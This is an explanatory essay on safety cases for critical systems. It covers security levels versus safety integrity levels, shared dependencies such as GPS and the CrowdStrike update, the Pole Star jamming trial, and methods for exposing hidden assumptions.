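# Security requirements in safety cases, and the hidden assumptions that undermine them

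## What a safety case is, and what changes when someone may attack the system

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Companies write safety cases for railway signalling, nuclear plants, offshore oil platforms and military equipment, and a regulator or independent assessor examines them before the system goes into service. The people who developed the method were thinking of accidents caused by worn parts, operator mistakes and design oversights. Security engineers worry about people who want a system to misbehave, and for a long time they had their own standards and paperwork. The two fields overlap where an attacker could cause the dangerous state that a safety case is supposed to rule out.

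### The parts of a safety case

*Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) outlines a safety case for an infusion pump, the bedside machine that feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. The example is small enough to show the whole structure of a safety case. The top claim, or statement that needs support, is that the pump on the ward delivers its service acceptably. The case splits this claim by time into two subclaims. The first is that the pump is adequate now. The second is that it will stay adequate, because the pump or another system will detect and handle later events such as a failed component.

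The first subclaim, that the pump is adequate now, holds if the nurses have the training to use it, someone has configured it correctly, and the hospital bought a sound pump. Trust in the purchased pump comes from an evaluation of one example, because nobody fully evaluates every pump that a hospital buys. The case therefore needs a claim that the example was sound and another that the supply chain delivers pumps equivalent to it. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that equivalence can be tricky to establish when a digital product has undergone "small" changes. The claim about the example divides into claims that its makers specified the right safety properties and implemented them, that they found and dealt with its hazards and vulnerabilities, and that they designed it to reduce the risks of everyday use, for instance by making it signal failures clearly.

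Evidence, such as test reports and analyses, sits at the bottom of the tree, and an argument connects it to a claim. For example, a month of correct doses on a test bench supports a claim about the ward only if there is reason to think the bench resembled the ward. That reason is the argument, which the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose model of reasoning lies behind most safety cases, called a warrant. Context sets the scope of a claim, such as which version of the pump, which drugs and which patients it covers. An assumption is a statement that the argument relies on but that the case deliberately offers no evidence for.

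Two notations for safety cases are common. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) diagrams put arguments under claims and evidence under arguments. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) uses rectangles for claims, parallelograms for reasoning steps and circles for references to evidence, with other symbols for context and assumptions.

Under the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) Community Standard* (2021), an assumption attached to a claim applies to the entire argument beneath that claim, without being repeated lower down. The standard's example is the assumption that the analysts have identified all credible hazards. Hundreds of boxes in a diagram may therefore depend on a single assumption near the top. The standard explicitly warns that using GSN does not establish the truth of an argument.

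### Why regulators ask for one

British law gives the clearest reason for wanting an argument instead of a completed checklist. *Safety-Critical Systems*, a lecture by Thomas (2017), explains that the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires anyone who creates a risk to reduce it until any further reduction would demand a sacrifice grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Engineers call a risk reduced this far "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. It would be grossly disproportionate to spend £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees, but not to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people. Most real decisions fall between these extremes and no formula settles them, so the company has to argue that it has reduced the risk far enough. Thomas, who was a director of the British safety regulator when he prepared the lecture, favours this arrangement because a company cannot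 excuse an accident by saying that it followed instructions.

European railway law is more permissive about how a company shows that a system is safe enough. Under a 2013 regulation on common safety methods, the company can follow recognised codes of practice, compare the system with an equivalent one already in use, or analyse the risks explicitly. But for signalling electronics, the European standard EN 50129 requires a safety case with prescribed contents. The draft text of CENELEC's *EN 50129:2026* (2026), the newest edition from Europe's electrotechnical standards body, defines a safety case more narrowly than the general definition does, as a documented demonstration that a product complies with its specified safety requirements. Under that definition, a security requirement that nobody has listed among the safety requirements need not be included in the case, however much safety depends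 on it.

### Hazards, threats and two scales from 1 to 4

A hazard is a state of a system that could lead to an accident, such as a pump running at ten times the prescribed rate. A threat is a possible deliberate action against a system, together with whoever might take it, such as a thief of hospital data who alters the pump's dose limits over the network. It helps to keep the terms separate, though they are easy to confuse because safety and security analyses look similar on paper. Braband (2017), in *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation*, remarks that what safety engineers call a hazard security engineers call a threat, and then explains why the same arithmetic does not work for both. As Bloomfield and colleagues point out, the pump has the same hazards whether or not anyone wants to attack it, but the judgement of how likely a hazard is to lead to an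 accident may change.

Safety and security engineering both grade requirements from 1 to 4. A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to a safety function, which is a task the system performs to keep people safe. A higher SIL means a lower tolerable failure rate and stricter rules for specifying, building and testing the function. A security level (SL), defined in the IEC 62443 standards for industrial control systems, depends on how capable an attacker the system should withstand.

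| Grade | SIL: tolerable dangerous failures per hour, for a function in continuous use | SL: what the system should withstand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Casual or unintended violation |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Simple means, low resources, generic skills, low motivation |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | Sophisticated means, moderate resources, skills specific to control systems, moderate motivation |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | Sophisticated means, extended resources, skills specific to control systems, high motivation |

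The levels in each row are not equivalent, so a SIL 4 function does not automatically need SL 4. Braband finds no simple match between the scales, because a SIL specifies a rate of dangerous failures and an SL describes the kind of person the system must withstand. He does conclude that every safety-related system should meet SL 1, because it covers slips and foreseeable misuse, which safety engineers have to deal with anyway.

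Security levels apply to parts of a system. Engineers first divide it into zones, groups of components with the same security requirements, and conduits, the controlled communication paths between zones. Every piece of hardware and software must belong to one or the other, and at least one conduit must lead to the outside world. In a hospital the pumps on a ward might form one zone and the server that holds the dose limits another, with the network link between them as the conduit. Each zone or conduit then receives its own security level, and the level can differ across seven groups of requirements, from user authentication to the availability of resources. (How engineers calculate the levels is a separate and rather contentious matter.)

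### Why an attack has no failure rate

Suppose the pump delivers a dangerous dose. Its motor may have worn out, its software may contain an error that appears only when a nurse changes the rate at a particular moment, or someone may have tampered with it. The patient suffers the same harm in each case, but the evidence that could have reassured an assessor beforehand is quite different for each cause.

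Failures from wear are relatively easy to quantify, because similar motors under similar loads fail at a fairly stable rate, which engineers can measure and use in a calculation for the whole device. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of running for t hours without one is e^(−λt). To be 99% confident that the true rate is no worse than λ, engineers need a failure-free run long enough for that chance to fall to 1%, which is about 4.6/λ hours. Thomas's example is a target of 10⁻⁴ failures per hour, which requires 46,000 hours of operation without a failure. The same calculation gives about 52 years for a single unit at the most lenient end of SIL 1, and about 52,000 years at the most lenient end of SIL 4.

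Design errors are harder to quantify. Thomas calls them systematic because the failure recurs whenever the triggering circumstances do. Safety engineers once left such failures out of their calculations, on the view that good practice would eliminate them, which is difficult to defend for software. Some engineers also argue that software cannot have a failure probability at all, since a given error always produces the same result. Thomas disagrees, because the circumstances that trigger the error arise unpredictably, and nobody fully knows how a complex program will respond to them. But an estimate from past operation is valid only if future inputs follow the same pattern as past ones, observers caught every dangerous failure, and nobody has changed the software. Running many pumps at once saves calendar time, but all three conditions still apply. Thomas concludes that valid evidence for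 failure rates below 10⁻⁴ per hour appears infeasible, and all four SILs require rates below that. The numbers in the SIL column are therefore targets much more than measurements, and safety engineers have less of an advantage over their security colleagues than they appear to have from the table.

A deliberate attack breaks the first condition. If an attacker knows about an input that would turn up by chance once in a thousand years, they can simply send it. Braband adds that the whole assessment can change as soon as a new vulnerability becomes known, even if the system itself hasn't changed. Security analysts assign likelihoods to attacks, but these rest on judgement about an adversary's intentions and abilities, and a safety authority has trouble accepting subjective figures when lives are at stake. Bertrand Ricque, a programme manager at the defence company Sagem, wrote in *EC 61508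 and cybersecurity* (2015), a mailing-list thread that Braband joined, that probability and consequence usually stay stable over the life of a system, but that an attacker's motives and skills, and the weaknesses open to them, also vary on the attacker's timescale.

Security evidence is still useful. A test can show that a pump rejects unsigned software, and a review can show that a network link carries only the permitted messages. But such evidence cannot provide a number to multiply by the motor's failure rate.

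### The old place for intruders

Railway engineers have always given attackers some consideration. When others on the mailing list complained that standards neglected security, Braband replied that EN 50129 had required the safety case to include a chapter on unauthorised access since the standard's first version in the 1990s. Its international counterpart, IEC 62425, has the same requirement, which covers physical access and access to information.

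Security had a small place in the standard. Braband (2017) counts only one requirement on unauthorised access in its tables of techniques. The standard considered security only where it affected safety, which often excluded denial-of-service attacks, since these block a system instead of misdirecting it. A companion standard on communication, IEC 62280, covers threats to messages between signalling equipment, but only those caused by technical faults and the environment, not by people. Its countermeasures stop some deliberate attacks but not others. Railways relied on extra measures, such as separate networks, for the rest.

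Braband compared railway practice with the 41 requirements that IEC 62443 sets for SL 1. Safety standards directly covered more than half of them, and good practice in railway systems usually covered about another quarter. The last quarter, mostly about availability and tracing who did what, had no usual place in a safety case. This coverage is respectable, but SL 1 addresses only the weakest grade of attacker, who may not intend any harm.

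A safety case from Danish rail illustrates ordinary practice on a small scale. Denmark's rail infrastructure manager, Banedanmark, hired the Norwegian research institute SINTEF to assess a Siemens safety case for a cabinet that houses train-protection electronics. *Safety Assessment Report DK-STM Cubicle* (Nordland, 2015) reviews the case heading by heading: the system definition, the quality and safety management reports, the technical safety report, the related safety cases and the conclusion. The calculated failure rates fell within the limits for SIL 4. Under "operation with external influences", the evidence was an environmental test report on immunity to electromagnetic interference, which Nordland accepted. The assessment does not discuss intruders. That seems reasonable for a metal cabinet without software, particularly as the electronics inside had their own safety case, but environmental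 testing alone would not be enough for a networked computer.

Signalling equipment is increasingly a networked computer. Bloomfield and colleagues observe that safety systems now consist largely of commodity hardware and software linked by standard protocols, and that the "air gap" supposed to isolate them is often a myth. An attacker can therefore study the same products at home and use flaws that others have found elsewhere. According to Braband, large railway operators also have tens of thousands of kilometres of track, far too much to guard, and their contracts usually demand support for more than 25 years. A judgement about likely attackers made at acceptance would have to stay right for decades. Yet EN 50126, the standard for the whole railway life cycle, does not consider attackers or malware, according to *A Security Architecture for Railway Signalling* (2020).

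Standards bodies have since given security a larger place, mostly by referring engineers to other documents. The second edition of IEC 62425, from IEC (2025), has a clause headed "Physical security and cybersecurity", and so does the draft of the new EN 50129. That draft contains no detailed cybersecurity requirements, so engineers have to look for them in other documents such as CENELEC's *CLC/TS 50701:2021* (2021), a railway specification, since revised, that aims to keep intentional attacks from compromising the safety or reliability of a system. The security work involved is considerable. In Europe's Rail's *SP SEC Detailed Risk Matrix* (2026), unauthorised access to IT systems is one entry in a long catalogue of threats, alongside manipulated hardware and products from unreliable sources, each with its own list of numbered security requirements.

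Much of the evidence for a signalling system's safety may therefore be in documents that the safety assessor did not commission and may not be equipped to judge. Can a safety case include the security requirements that matter for safety, or can it only refer to them? And what happens to the case when its assumptions are false or unwritten? The second question is older than computer security, but attackers make it more pressing. Bloomfield and colleagues note that safety cases often leave a system's environment implicit, which is no longer adequate once that environment includes people with resources and intentions. For example, the pump's safety case might depend on only hospital staff being able to reach the network, without saying so. That might be true on the day the pump is evaluated and stop being true when a contractor connects a laptop. This is a hidden assumption, meaning a condition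 that an argument needs but does not state, or states but never checks. Hidden assumptions are especially hard to find in accidental systems, where separately designed systems have come to interact or share a dependency without anyone designing the whole.

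## How systems come to share dependencies that no safety case mentions

*Accidental Systems* (Rushby, 2007), an account given to developers of networked medical devices, describes how accidental systems often begin. Someone connects parts, or whole systems, that other people built for their own purposes. The connections do what everyone wants most of the time, but they also allow interactions that nobody anticipated, and some of those end in accidents.

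Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, gave the example of a blood pressure sensor connected to a hospital bed. The reading changes with the height of the bed, so it makes sense to let software correct it when a nurse raises the bed. But an alarm for dangerously low blood pressure now depends on the bed's height sensor, which is as critical as the alarm. The bed's manufacturer probably did not build the height sensor to that standard, and had no reason to.

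### Five routes from one system to another

Rushby listed five routes by which separately designed parts can affect each other.

| Route | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Between computing components | An alarm relies on data from a less critical device, such as the bed |
| Through shared resources | An X-ray image cannot reach the operating room because payroll traffic has clogged the network |
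| Through the thing under control, here the patient | Two devices act on one body, and each contains a model that omits what the other changes |
| Through human operators | An airliner's automatic speed protection starts a climb when the pilots expect a descent, and they fight it |
| Through the wider environment | A system changes one relationship in the world on purpose and another by mistake |

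Two medical devices can interact through the patient's body even if neither has a network port, and this connection is easy to overlook. If an infusion pump delivers an opioid, the drug slows the patient's breathing, and a ventilator at the same bedside responds to the change.

Engineers miss such interactions even in systems they designed as a whole. Rushby described test flights of an experimental F-16 fighter whose flight computers ran in parallel channels, so that the others could carry on if one failed. On flight 44, no hardware failed, but small timing differences and sensor noise led each channel to declare the others faulty. The designers had not anticipated that two channels would fail simultaneously, and the analogue backup did not take over. The aircraft flew home on a single digital channel, which nobody had designed it to do. Dale Mackall, a NASA engineer, found that nearly all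 the failure indications in the test programme came from design oversights about computers that were not synchronised.

That aircraft at least had a designer, and someone whose job was to explain what happened. The US aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but certifies smaller components only as part of one of these, because nobody knows how to infer a component's behaviour in a system from how it behaves on its own. An accidental system has no equivalent procedure because nobody submits it for approval. Rushby offered partial remedies, such as having each component's developers write down what they assume about the other components, but no general method.

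He did not advise against connecting medical devices. He thought that for the time being almost any connection was likely to be better than none, just as a consumer GPS unit in a private pilot's cockpit was better than none. He expected the system accidents to come later, after people had made the easy gains.

### Backups that use the same signal

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is the best known of several satellite navigation systems. Its satellites broadcast precisely timed signals, and a receiver normally needs at least four of them to calculate its position and the time. Many users want only the time. Mobile phone networks use it to synchronize their transmitters, and financial firms use it to timestamp trades. The signal is extremely weak when it arrives, because each satellite transmits less than 100 watts from at least 20,000 km away. A receiver on the ground may get as little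 as 10⁻¹⁶ watts.

Four years after Rushby's talk, a working group chaired by Martyn Thomas applied the idea of accidental systems to satellite navigation. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Global Navigation Space Systems* (2011) concluded that services with nothing else in common had become an accidental system, because losing the satellite signals could disrupt them all at once. This stretches Rushby's definition, because services that merely receive the same broadcast need not be connected to each other. In BBC News' *UK 'over-reliant' on GPS signals, engineers warn*, Jim Norton, a member of the group, emphasised that people do not know such a system exists because they do not understand the interdependencies.

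This can happen even when everybody has done competent work. In a simplified example, an ambulance service uses satellite positioning to send the nearest vehicle to each call. Its safety case claims that if satellite positioning fails, crews will report their locations by radio, and it cites drills in which they did so. The radio network's own safety case claims that if its base stations fail, emergency crews can use mobile phones, and it cites good coverage figures. The phone company has never promised to be anyone's backup. All three use GPS, the ambulance service for position and the two networks for timing.

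An assessor could examine each document closely and find nothing wrong with it. The ambulance service's case relies on the radio working when the positions are missing. In nearly every past failure the radio did work, because the cause was a broken part inside one system. The case holds only if no single event removes both the radio and the positions, but nobody has written that condition down. It falls outside both the ambulance team's subject and the radio team's, so neither would be likely to think of checking it.

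The Royal Academy of Engineering described a similar case, in which the same disruption causes accidents and hinders the emergency response. False signals over a city could cause road accidents while also disrupting the emergency services' dispatch, navigation and communications. At sea, in fog or at night, jamming could cause a collision and also make emergency beacons send rescuers the wrong position. Nobody oversees all the services that depend on the signals, so nobody can reliably predict the effects of a serious disruption.

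The report found that safety-critical systems rarely relied wholly on satellite navigation, although the railway industry's safety body expected it to enter signalling and train control within the decade. Thomas told BBC News that no calamity was imminent, and that the concern was interdependence "between systems that people think are backing each other up". In a keynote to safety engineers, *Accidental Systems, Hidden Assumptions and Safety Assurance*, Thomas (2012) said that services that seem independent may fail together, and that a disruption may affect both a primary system and its backup.

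Testing may not expose the dependency either, because services that lose the signal together can stop at different times. When a timing receiver loses the satellite signal, it relies on its internal oscillator. The cheapest oscillators cannot hold the time on their own, but a crystal in a temperature-controlled oven can do so for hours, and a rubidium atomic clock can carry a network for days or even months. A phone company with good oscillators could unplug its antenna for an hour, notice no effect and conclude that it does not need GPS.

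One possible remedy is to add receivers for a second satellite system, such as Europe's Galileo. Thomas, in an earlier magazine article, *Global Navigation Satellite Systems*, rejected this as a backup because a jamming signal or solar storm that disrupted GPS could disrupt the other systems too. The Royal Academy of Engineering saw some value in it, since a second constellation does protect against faults confined to the first, such as operators uploading bad orbit data. Both views are correct, because two sources are independent only with respect to particular causes. A safety case that calls them "independent" without naming those causes doesn't give a reviewer enough to check.

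Some of the causes are very hard to foresee. In 2002 a badly installed CCTV camera in Douglas, on the Isle of Man, blocked GPS reception for a kilometre around, and few safety cases consider interference from neighbours' cameras.

### What a shared dependency does to the numbers

Suppose a safety function has two channels, a primary and a backup, and each fails once in 1,000 demands, meaning occasions when the function is needed. If the channels fail independently, the chance that both fail on the same demand is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. This reduction is the main reason for having a backup, because it lets two ordinary pieces of equipment provide one very reliable function.

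Now suppose that both channels need the same signal, and that the signal is unavailable once in 10,000 demands. Call that probability q, and let r be the chance that a channel fails for reasons of its own while the signal is present. Then

P(both fail) = q + (1 − q) × r²

To keep each channel's total failure rate at one in 1,000, r has to be about 0.0009. The second term is then about 0.0000008, and the total is 0.0001008. Both channels therefore fail together about once in 10,000 demands, which is about 100 times as often as claimed in the safety case. The signal causes more than 99% of these double failures.

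Only a smaller q lowers this figure much. Engineers usually respond to a disappointing figure by improving the channels or adding another. Here, making each channel's own failures ten times rarer still gives about one in 10,000, and so does adding a third channel that uses the signal. To get back to roughly one in a million, the signal would have to be missing less than once in a million demands.

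The problem would not show up in either channel's own records. Each channel fails once in 1,000 demands, as claimed, and nine out of ten of its failures are independent of the other channel. Reliability engineers call the fraction of a channel's failures that come from common causes the beta factor. Here it is 10%, so the backup makes total failure only about 10 times less likely, instead of the 1,000 times expected if the channels were independent. Measuring the beta factor directly would require comparing the failure logs of both channels, which in an accidental system belong to different organisations.

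Rushby raised a related doubt about the evidence in safety cases. Certifiers ask for more kinds of evidence at higher levels of integrity because they believe that different methods of checking will miss different errors. He was suspicious of this belief because a similar one, that programs written by separate teams to the same specification fail independently, had turned out to be false.

### Why a jammer spoils even the corrected figure

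A jammer is a radio transmitter that drowns out the satellite signals. In 2011 one cost less than £20 online. A spoofer transmits counterfeit signals, so the receiver calculates a false position or time.

The quantity q is the chance that the signal is missing when someone needs it, whereas a monitoring record gives the proportion of time for which it is missing. These are the same only if outages are unrelated to need. That is a fair assumption for satellite faults, which do not depend on whether a particular ship is in fog. It may not hold for jamming, so accounting for jamming by raising q from one in 10,000 to a somewhat larger number taken from a monitoring record could be wrong.

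A harbour might lose the signal on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. An attacker who chooses the day can pick a foggy one with a tanker in the entrance, and on that day the chance that both channels are missing is close to one. The long-run average may still be one day in 27 years, and the harbour's record will look excellent until the attack.

Most people who jam GPS are not trying to cause an accident. Thomas mentioned car thieves, and drivers who do not want their employers to know where they are. Even so, the amount of jamming depends on how much people gain from it. If a government introduced road charges based on satellite tracking, the signal would become less reliable for ambulances, and no past record could have predicted by how much. (The Royal Academy of Engineering recommended designing such schemes so that drivers gain little by jamming them.)

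A more defensible approach is to assume that the signal has been lost, without estimating how often that will happen, and determine what still works. This analysis may include a probability, such as the chance that the crew's radar also fails, but that probability describes equipment rather than an adversary.

### The Pole Star trial

To know what still works without a GPS signal, one has to know how equipment behaves when the signal is lost, which can be quite strange. In April 2008 the lighthouse authorities of the United Kingdom and Ireland and a British defence laboratory jammed GPS off Flamborough Head, on England's east coast, and sailed a ship through the jammed area. The Royal Academy of Engineering reprinted their account.

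The jammer was a professional unit with a maximum power of about 1.6 watts, and it covered the frequency band that civilian receivers use. The ship, the *Pole Star*, sailed back and forth between two points, crossing the main beam and the weaker beams at either side. The route extended far enough beyond the jammed zone for the equipment to recover each time. The organisers had fully briefed the crew, who expected their GPS equipment to fail.

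When the ship entered the zone, alarms sounded on the bridge over about ten minutes. They came from the GPS receivers, the transponder that broadcasts the ship's position to other vessels, the system that automatically holds the ship in place, the gyrocompass calibration and the emergency calling system. The crew recognised each alarm and silenced it. The electronic chart they normally used to see their position stopped updating, and some of them became so frustrated that the monitor was switched off. They still had paper charts. At night, the same alarms might have reached a lone officer who was not expecting them.

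The researchers had fitted three extra receivers. Two were ordinary marine models that improve their accuracy with corrections from a station on shore, and the third was a more expensive surveying receiver. All three lost the satellites. The marine receivers kept their radio link to the shore station at Flamborough Head, but that station used the same satellite signal and the jammer had affected it too, so it had no corrections to send.

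Each receiver flags its data as valid or invalid, and the researchers kept only the data flagged as valid. Even so, as the two marine receivers entered and left the jammed zone, they gave wrong positions, some of which were tens of kilometres from the ship. On one plotted run, most of the reported speeds were above 100 knots, and the highest exceeded 5,000 knots. The survey receiver gave no position during interference, which was the safest possible response. The ship's own receivers reported inflated speeds for a while and then stopped giving positions.

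The errors were worst when the ship was heading north and its superstructure partly shielded the antennas from the jammer. The researchers suggested that the jamming and satellite signals then stayed similar in strength for longer, which prolonged what they called a "moment of indecision". A weaker attack can therefore do more damage than a stronger one, because a strong jammer at least stops the receiver from giving a position.

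The trial used one ship and one jammer, and the researchers had to mount the extra antennas on a deck rail with a poor view of the sky because the mast lacked space. Its error rates should not be applied to other ships. But the trial does disprove a general assumption behind many safety arguments, that a receiver will indicate when it has no usable signal. The validity flag did not help, because the receiver producing the wrong data also set the flag. A speed of 5,000 knots is easy to recognise as an error, but in other trials jammed receivers placed vehicles only tens or hundreds of metres from their true positions, with speeds wrong by a few knots, which a watchkeeper could easily believe.

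One navigation source, enhanced Loran (eLoran), kept working during the jamming. It uses powerful low-frequency transmitters on the ground and was accurate to 8.1 metres 95% of the time.

### Interference in 2025 and 2026

Deliberate interference with satellite navigation is now routine in parts of the world. According to the airline trade association IATA (2026), reports of jamming rose by 67% between 2023 and 2025, and reports of spoofing by 193%. Some of that increase may come from pilots becoming better at recognising interference and more willing to report it. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) avoids this problem by using data that aircraft record automatically. Aircraft lost GPS 28.1 times per 1,000 flights in 2021, 39.9 times in 2023 and, on provisional figures, 57.1 times in 2025. The rate doubled over those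 four years, though it barely rose in the last one. These figures count lost signals. IATA is still developing a measure for spoofing, in which the receiver keeps working but reports the wrong position.

Aircraft systems also share a dependency on GPS. Interference can degrade the position that the flight computer uses. On the same flight, it can cause the terrain warning system, which exists partly to protect the crew from navigation errors, to give false commands to pull up, or no command when it should. IATA also lists the loss of position broadcasts, collision avoidance and data links to controllers as possible effects. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, a significant number of receivers exposed to interference took more than 30 minutes to recover, so the crew may still be without GPS long after leaving the affected area.

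Aviation has coped so far. The accident rate fell from 1.42 per million flights in 2024 to 1.32 in 2025, and IATA credits redundant systems with keeping flights safe despite interference. These include inertial navigation and ground-based radio beacons, which don't need satellites. But beacons cost money, and governments have been removing some of them. IATA wants states to keep the essential ones, particularly instrument landing systems. It also wants controllers to have an altitude alarm that uses the aircraft's pressure reading instead of satellite data.

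Average rates of GPS interference conceal large differences between times and places. HEXBIRD's *GPS interference over the southern North Sea, 9 November 2026* reports that about 80 aircraft lost GPS there within 19 minutes, and traces the source to sea level north of the Dutch island of Texel. A popular public map of daily interference showed nothing unusual that day. At sea, Windward's *GPS Jamming Is Now a Mainstream Maritime Threat* estimated 978,000 jamming events in the first quarter of 2026, with 98% in the Middle East Gulf and roughly 20,000 in the rest of the world. Windward sells ship-tracking services, and its total depends on how it defines an event, but a worldwide rate would still be far too low for the Gulf and far too high for nearly everywhere else.

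It would also be wrong at most times. The Gulf figures rose sharply after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February. Windward counted nearly 1,100 affected ships within 24 hours and more than 1,650 on 7 March. Some symptoms resembled those on the *Pole Star*. Defense Mirror's *Ship Clusters Appear near Strait of Hormuz* describes a tanker near Jebel Ali that reported a speed of 102.2 knots, when ships of its type travel at about 16.

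Experienced crews can often manage without GPS. Todd Humphreys, a specialist in satellite navigation, explained in Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can't trust their navigation screens* that they recognise absurd positions and fall back on radar, binoculars and the shoreline. But each ship's identification beacon takes its position from the same compromised GPS receiver and broadcasts the false location to other ships. So a captain who is steering correctly by radar may still be misleading everyone nearby. A safety case that covered only that ship, with radar as the backup for GPS, would have omitted this hazard.

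### The slow return of a ground-based backup

Thomas and the Academy both wanted eLoran as the independent source and worried about its funding. Fifteen years later, Britain is still planning a national system. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *eLoran Programme* (2025), a notice to potential suppliers, sets targets of a first service by the start of 2028 and full service by 2030, but states that these dates are not a firm commitment. The armed forces have a separate two-year, £6 million project for a deployable version, according to the Ministry of Defence's *UK Armed Forces better protected with new jamming proof navigation tech*.

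Countries that experience regular jamming have moved faster. South Korea, which has long suffered interference from North Korea, plans three more eLoran stations, according to *GPS Backup* (2026) by RNTF, a foundation that campaigns for such systems. In Canada, eLoran was still a proposal in November 2026, according to RNTF's *eLoran proposal in Canada, research in Europe* (2026).

A second source is independent of the first only if its inputs are too. If eLoran transmitters took their time from GPS, jamming near a transmitter could eventually affect both GPS and eLoran. The British plan avoids this by taking time from the National Physical Laboratory. The Royal Academy of Engineering hoped that manufacturers would build eLoran into ordinary satellite receivers, which would be cheap and convenient. But a software fault in the combined receiver could remove both sources, so a safety case would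 have to treat the receiver as a shared dependency.

### When the shared dependency is a security product

Software can create the same kind of accidental system, even without an attacker. On 19 July 2024 the American company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, a program that monitors computers for signs of intrusion. Part of Falcon runs in the core of the Windows operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, by Microsoft's estimate, and many had to be repaired by hand. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included computers in hospitals, which postponed operations, and in emergency call centres in several American states. Many family doctors in England lost access to appointments and patient records.

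The hospitals and call centres had little in common apart from a supplier, and most of their managers had probably never considered that patient care depended on it. A standby server would not have helped if it ran the same program and received the same update. Years of trouble-free operation would not have been good evidence of reliability either, because the update changed the software overnight on every machine that received it.

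Falcon's purpose was to meet a security requirement. A hospital that installed it on every computer, as a security auditor might well recommend, gave all its computers a new way to fail at the same time. The security team would have recorded the installation as a reduction in risk. Unless someone told the safety team, the safety case would still have included the claim that one computer could serve as a backup for another.

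## Finding the assumptions, and how well reviewers do it

Engineers find hidden assumptions in a safety case better by following procedures that force them to write down something the case left out than by rereading it from beginning to end, because the text doesn't show where an assumption is missing. The procedure that takes the least effort starts with a list of everything the system needs from outside.

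### Asking what happens when a service disappears

For each item on the list, the engineer asks what would happen if it were unavailable for 10 minutes, 2 hours, 5 days or a month. These durations come from the Royal Academy of Engineering, which wanted providers to disclose in their service descriptions any direct or indirect reliance on satellite navigation and explain their plans for outages of these lengths. The same question applies to mains power, a cloud provider or a supplier of software updates. The engineer then asks it about each backup.

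Different durations catch different assumptions. Take the ambulance service whose crews will report their positions by radio if satellite positioning fails, with mobile phones behind the radio. Suppose that the radio network keeps time with crystal oscillators in temperature-controlled ovens, and the phone company with rubidium clocks. The answers might look like this:

| Satellite signal lost for | Vehicle positions | Radio | Phones |
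|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Lost | Works | Works |
| 2 hours | Lost | Probably works | Works |
| 5 days | Lost | Probably fails | Probably work |
| 1 month | Lost | Fails | May fail |

The claim that radio will replace the missing positions holds in the top half of the table but probably not in the bottom half. An afternoon drill would still have supported the claim.

Longer outages also test assumptions about people. A dispatcher can probably track vehicles on a whiteboard for two hours, but over five days the number of trained dispatchers matters. The Academy found that many organisations had a backup that did not need GPS but did not practise enough with it, and that some users were not fully competent to operate it. It suggested that the British government consider jamming the signals for a few hours, with warnings, so that users could test their plans.

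Reviewers benefit from a procedure for asking whether the backup shares the dependency, even though the question seems obvious. Sandom (2011), in *Safety Assurance*, notes that the sociologist Charles Perrow had described almost exactly the failure at the Fukushima nuclear plant before it happened. Perrow wrote that a hurricane could cut a plant's external power and easily disable its emergency generators as well. In March 2011 an earthquake cut the power at Fukushima, and the tsunami that followed flooded the generators. Sandom concedes some hindsight here, since safety engineers normally deal only with "credible" events, but wants them to justify and document what they take to be credible. Those judgments can be wrong. *Murphy Was an Optimist*, a talk by the Honeywell engineer Driscoll, says that designers call failures "not credible" that can happen far more often than the requirements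 allow.

The questions about outages cover only the loss of a service. The receivers on the *Pole Star* were most misleading while they were still reporting positions, some of them tens of kilometres wrong, so it is worth also asking what happens if the service stays up but provides wrong information. The list also depends on what suppliers disclose. An ambulance manager is unlikely to know that the phone company takes its time from GPS unless the phone company says so.

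### Matching each assumption to a guarantee

Inside the system, the developers of each component can write down what the component guarantees and what it assumes about everything around it. For each assumption, someone then looks for another component that guarantees it. Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning. Rushby recommended it to medical device developers, either as an informal discipline or with mathematical proof.

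Suppose a server sets an infusion pump's rate every minute. The pump guarantees that the patient's total dose stays within safe limits and that it reports this total accurately, assuming that every rate the server sets is safe given the dose so far. The server guarantees that every rate it sets is safe, assuming that the pump's reports are accurate. The conclusion that both guarantees hold is sound, although it looks circular because each relies on the other. At the start, the pump has delivered nothing and correctly reports zero, so the server sets a safe rate for the first minute. The pump delivers that rate, so the total is still safe and the next report is still accurate. The same reasoning applies to every later minute.

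The argument requires that order in time. If each component's guarantee depended on the other's guarantee holding at the same instant, both could fail together without either component being at fault.

The most useful result is often an assumption with no matching guarantee. The blood pressure alarm in Rushby's example relies on the hospital bed to report its height correctly, but the bed's manufacturer may never have promised that. If not, someone has to improve the height sensor or design the alarm to work without it.

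Rushby also suggested putting some assumptions into the data. A sensor can send each reading with a use-by date instead of the time of measurement, so the receiver doesn't have to guess how long the reading stays valid. It can send a range instead of a single value. It can also label a blood pressure reading as raw or already corrected for bed height, so that two devices don't both apply the correction or both leave it out.

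Operators make assumptions too, and a computer can search for the wrong ones. Rushby's example was the autopilot of the MD-88 airliner. A pilot might learn from the manual that once the altitude capture is armed, the aircraft will level off at the chosen height whichever climb mode the pilot selects. But the autopilot has a separate mode for the last part of the climb, and a pilot who selects another climb mode at that point cancels the capture, so the aircraft keeps climbing. If an analyst writes the pilot's version and the real one as states and transitions, a program can compare them over every possible sequence of events and report where they differ.

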